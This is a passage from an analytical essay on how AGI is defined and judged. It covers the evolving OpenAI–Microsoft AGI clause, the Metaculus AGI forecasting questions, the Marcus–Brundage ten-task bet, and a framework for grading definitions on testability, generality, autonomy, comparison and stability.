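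"Most economically valuable work" is a vague basis for deciding who owns what, and in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's account of the agreement, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the original definition, not a replacement. The figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors. OpenAI's announcements about the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention it.

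The reported wording of the profit threshold required only the ability to generate the money, so somebody would still have had to judge how much a system could earn before it had earned it. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion over many years from advertisements next to a decent chatbot. Two companies with equally good AGI might cut prices until neither made much. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration.

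### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon (Fortune, 2025). The agreement also made AGI less important to the deal, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

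Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms in which AGI doesn't appear at all.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models through an API | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
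| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The payments gave both companies a reason to be partial. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so verified AGI would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would have recovered roughly 27 cents of each dollar it lost through the value of its shares, but it still had good reason to hope that the panel would say no.

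An outside panel was therefore an improvement, but the announcement didn't explain who would choose the experts or what evidence they would use. Its terms also had different triggers. The payments would stop when the panel verified AGI, while a limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology applied until somebody "declared" it. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had taken a year to verify it, the limit might have ended a year before the payments did.

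In February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the companies didn't explain why they changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role. The panel could still have something to decide if the October rule on research methods survives. But Greg Brockman said in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which suggests that the panel has nothing left to decide.

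The companies don't need an expert to determine when 2030 has ended, but the payments no longer depend on AGI. Even if AI does most of the world's work by 2028, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until the end of 2030 or until it reaches the cap. Although they could spend far more on lawyers than most people who argue about AGI, the companies evidently preferred these terms to a dispute over a definition.

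### Metaculus and the Atari game

Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first "general" AI. For each, a single system must pass four tests.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot competition | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it |
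| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, using only images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

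A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. Anyone who knows how suitcases work can tell that "it" means the trophy in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four easier tests, which the question's author thought a typical college-educated person could complete.

Both questions also require a "unified" system. Under the weaker question's wording, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while playing the game. This requirement rules out connecting four specialised programs and calling the result general.

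Forecasters expected the weaker milestone too early. When the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus community's forecast was 18 October 2025. One trader bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the unified-system rule. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four requirements, all but the Atari game.

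Even three out of four may be generous, because Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT, while the question requires a single model to meet every criterion. A newer model could probably do all three, but someone would have to demonstrate it or its developers would have to state credibly that it could.

The Turing test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four requirements because it was the only adversarial one, in which judges could look for a system's weaknesses. GPT-4.5's best-known success came in five-minute conversations. Metaculus' administrators noted that judges in earlier Loebner contests had asked chatbots Winograd questions, and they interpreted the requirement as calling for reasonably well-informed judges, so whether GPT-4.5 passed depends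 on how well-informed the judges have to be.

AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle with *Montezuma's Revenge*. GPT-6 Astra has already mastered unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but those are turn-based, while the Atari game requires a player to jump over a skull at the right moment. AI companies also have little reason to work on it, since no customer needs a model that can explore all 24 rooms. The forecasting question could therefore remain open long after AI has become able to meet its requirements.

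Conversely, a narrowly trained system could count as unified. A company could train one language model intensively on SAT maths, Winograd questions and this particular game. The model would meet the requirement because it could do all the tasks and talk about its progress, yet it might be no better than before at anything else.

The harder question has similar problems. It requires a system to build a scale-model Ferrari, which has many parts smaller than a light bulb, and in July Google DeepMind's robot model still usually failed to screw in a light bulb. A system could do every job that people do on a computer and still fail to build the Ferrari. Someone who uses OpenAI's definition of AGI would then say that AGI had arrived years before the question resolved.

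Other forecasters worry that even the harder question's criteria are too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a prediction market on whether the system that eventually meets them will deserve to be called AGI. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities, might qualify. At one point traders gave a 76 percent chance that the question was too weak, though very little money was involved. When the market opened, Metaculus forecasters expected the system between 2026 and 2047. If the traders were right about the criteria, that range shouldn't be read as a forecast of AGI.

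The harder question sets four precise tests, but in a dispute its author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote whether a system qualifies. Metaculus' current guidelines don't give question authors that power.

### Ten tasks, with $22,000 for charity

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Each also promised to donate his own stake if he wins, so the winner in effect decides where all $22,000 goes.

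At those odds, Brundage needed a chance of winning above about 91 percent (20 ÷ 22) for the bet to favour him, while Marcus needed only about 9 percent. The two men later warned readers not to conclude from this that Marcus lacked confidence, because the odds reflected how strongly Brundage felt. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

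The two men must agree on the judges, who have broad discretion and may take months after the deadline to decide. The table therefore gives a rough, unofficial assessment for December 2026.

| Task | Evidence so far | Has AI done it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers | Needs a trial with films the model can't have read about | Unclear |
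| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave this a 99% chance before 2030 | Probably |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without made-up facts | Needs editors to compare and check them | Unclear |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, though those games are small | Probably |
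| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Needs lawyers to check the arguments and citations | Unclear |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Claude wrote a C compiler almost alone, but "bug-free" is a very high standard | Doubtful |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction almost unaided | Critics still find AI fiction poor | No |
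| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays almost unaided | No comparable success | No |
| 9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries almost unaided | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician steering | Arguable |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups | Almost certainly |

The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups are the best evidence for any of the ten tasks. Computers checked both, so nobody has to rely on Anthropic's or Axiom Math's opinion of its own work. Marcus and Brundage also made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An AI can now pass by converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, if they rely on results already in computer-readable libraries or results it can reach with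 limited extra reading. Agents that rebuilt the enormous proof about finite simple groups should be able to convert 20 ordinary papers.

For the scientific discovery task, many mathematicians would surely consider the Riemann proof "paradigm-shifting", but Levent Alpöge's guidance may have been more than the "little or no human involvement" allowed. OpenAI's 377 mathematical results needed much less guidance, but a judge would have to decide whether any of them was important enough, and whether mathematics counts as science for this task.

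Under Brundage's terms, the judges are supposed to decide whether a task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has tried because it isn't commercially useful. This avoids the problem that may be keeping the Metaculus question open.

A single model doesn't have to do all the tasks. Marcus and Brundage ruled out ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring, since people also need to watch films before they can write good screenplays. Two or three related models might be acceptable, and the judges can comment on how general the models are.

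### Does eight out of ten ask for too much?

A reader of the announcement objected that prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries go well beyond AGI, since very few people can produce them. He thought Marcus had "got a good deal". Marcus and Brundage describe the list as four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four at the limits of what the most capable people can do.

The threshold of eight makes the objection stronger. An AI that did everything in the first two groups would score only six, so it would also need two of the hardest four. It should be able to formalise proofs, but it would still have to produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. Very few people, if any, could score eight alone.

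If AI writing stays too mediocre to pass the book and screenplay tasks, Brundage can win only if AI passes all eight of the others. A few bugs in a long program could then lose him the bet. If AI had a 90 percent chance of passing each of the eight, and the results were independent, its chance of passing them all would be 43 percent. The results aren't independent, because a better model would probably improve at most of the tasks, so the real chance would be higher.

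Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They did not agree that fewer would show a lack of it, and fewer would not. An AI that understood films, learned games, argued cases and wrote good software could match people at most cognitive work, and Marcus would still win the bet comfortably. According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited the same tasks when he rejected Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived, but falling short of eight is much weaker evidence against AGI than reaching eight would be for it.

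### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposed a way to judge whether a definition of AGI is suitable for settling disputes. He grades it high, partial or low on five criteria:

1. Testability: whether the definition supplies a test with a result that competent people would agree on.
2. Generality: whether it requires a broad range of abilities that the claimant can't choose afterwards, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
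3. Autonomy: whether it states clearly if the AI must act on its own. A definition that says answering prompts is enough can score as high as one that requires independence.
4. Comparison: whether it specifies which people, or what other standard, the AI must match.
5. Stability: whether results from different years remain comparable, with a record of any changes to the rule.

He applied these criteria to one example of each main kind of definition.

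| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people on many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill learning, measured by ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

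None of the five has a high mark for stability. ARC Prize, for example, published its reasons for replacing the first ARC-AGI test, but the second was so much harder that people couldn't compare scores on the two. The first definition in the table, which makes it easiest to announce AGI, has the worst marks. Aguilera Briones also included the view that AGI can't have a single definition because people value different kinds of intelligence. That view scored low on testability and had no threshold for him to grade on the other criteria.

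He did not calculate a total because a single number would hide the disagreements he wanted people to see. He also added an audit that records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular answer, who decides, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rule.

An obvious objection to Aguilera Briones's framework is that he has interests too. He accepts that his criteria reflect his own view of what a definition is for and that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted them. He replies that he doesn't certify any system as AGI and that anyone can dispute his marks. That answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but it doesn't show that two people using his criteria would give the same marks, and he concedes that nobody has tested whether they would.

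He audited the OpenAI–Microsoft clause but didn't grade it, and he didn't consider the Metaculus questions or the bet. Applying his rules to them gives roughly these results.

| Criterion | The 2019 contract | Weakly general AI on Metaculus | The Marcus–Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Partial | High, except for the Turing test | Partial, because judges must decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means |
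| Generality | Partial | High | High |
| Autonomy | Partial | Partial | Partial, because only three tasks limit human help |
| Comparison | Partial | High | Partial |
| Stability | Partial | Partial | Partial, because the two men clarified tasks later |

The contract gets the same marks as OpenAI's charter because it uses almost the same definition. The contract, the Metaculus question and the wager between Marcus and Brundage differ more on the audit. OpenAI's board originally had sole authority over a decision from which OpenAI could profit. On Metaculus, neither the question's author nor its forecasters stand to gain billions from the answer. Marcus and Brundage each have an interest in the result, but neither can choose a judge without the other's consent.

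### When a good rule gives the wrong answer

The Metaculus question has the best marks of the three, yet an AI trained specifically for its four tests could satisfy it without being general. It gets a high mark for generality because its author fixed a varied list of tests in advance. That criterion doesn't measure whether success on those tests predicts success at anything else. Aguilera Briones warns that a high mark means people can use the definition to settle a dispute, not that the definition describes intelligence correctly.

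Adding more tests would help, but companies can train for those too. A panel of judges, like the search teams in Shane Legg's proposed test, can respond to what it finds. If a model explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the judges could then give it a different old game. They could also disregard a trivial failure, such as one misplaced part on the model Ferrari.

The disadvantage is that people have to trust the judges. Experts often disagree about quality, as the safety researchers in the TASTE study did at first. A majority vote reduces ordinary mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help if all three share the same prejudice or owe their positions to the same company.

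The way a panel is chosen may therefore matter more than how distinguished its members are. Marcus and Brundage's arrangement is better in this respect than what OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed, because each side can reject judges who seem likely to favour the other. But mutual agreement protects only the two people making the bet. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate when their definition became inconvenient, but a country that wrote the same definition into its laws would have had no say in the change.

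One sensible compromise is to require a system to pass fixed tests and then let a panel reject it only for reasons agreed in advance. For the Metaculus question, the panel might be allowed to reject a system if its developers trained it specifically for the tests or if it fails similar tasks of equal difficulty. A panel biased toward a company couldn't declare success early, because it couldn't approve a system that had failed the tests. A panel biased against the company could still reject its system unfairly, but it would have to name a task the system had failed, and other people could try that task.

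Judges can also rule on trial cases before making the decision that settles a wager. Once Marcus and Brundage agree on how much extra reading the test allows, their panel could try an AI on 20 mathematical papers. Both sides would then see how strictly the judges apply the rules and still have a year to agree on what "bug-free" and "Pulitzer-caliber" mean.
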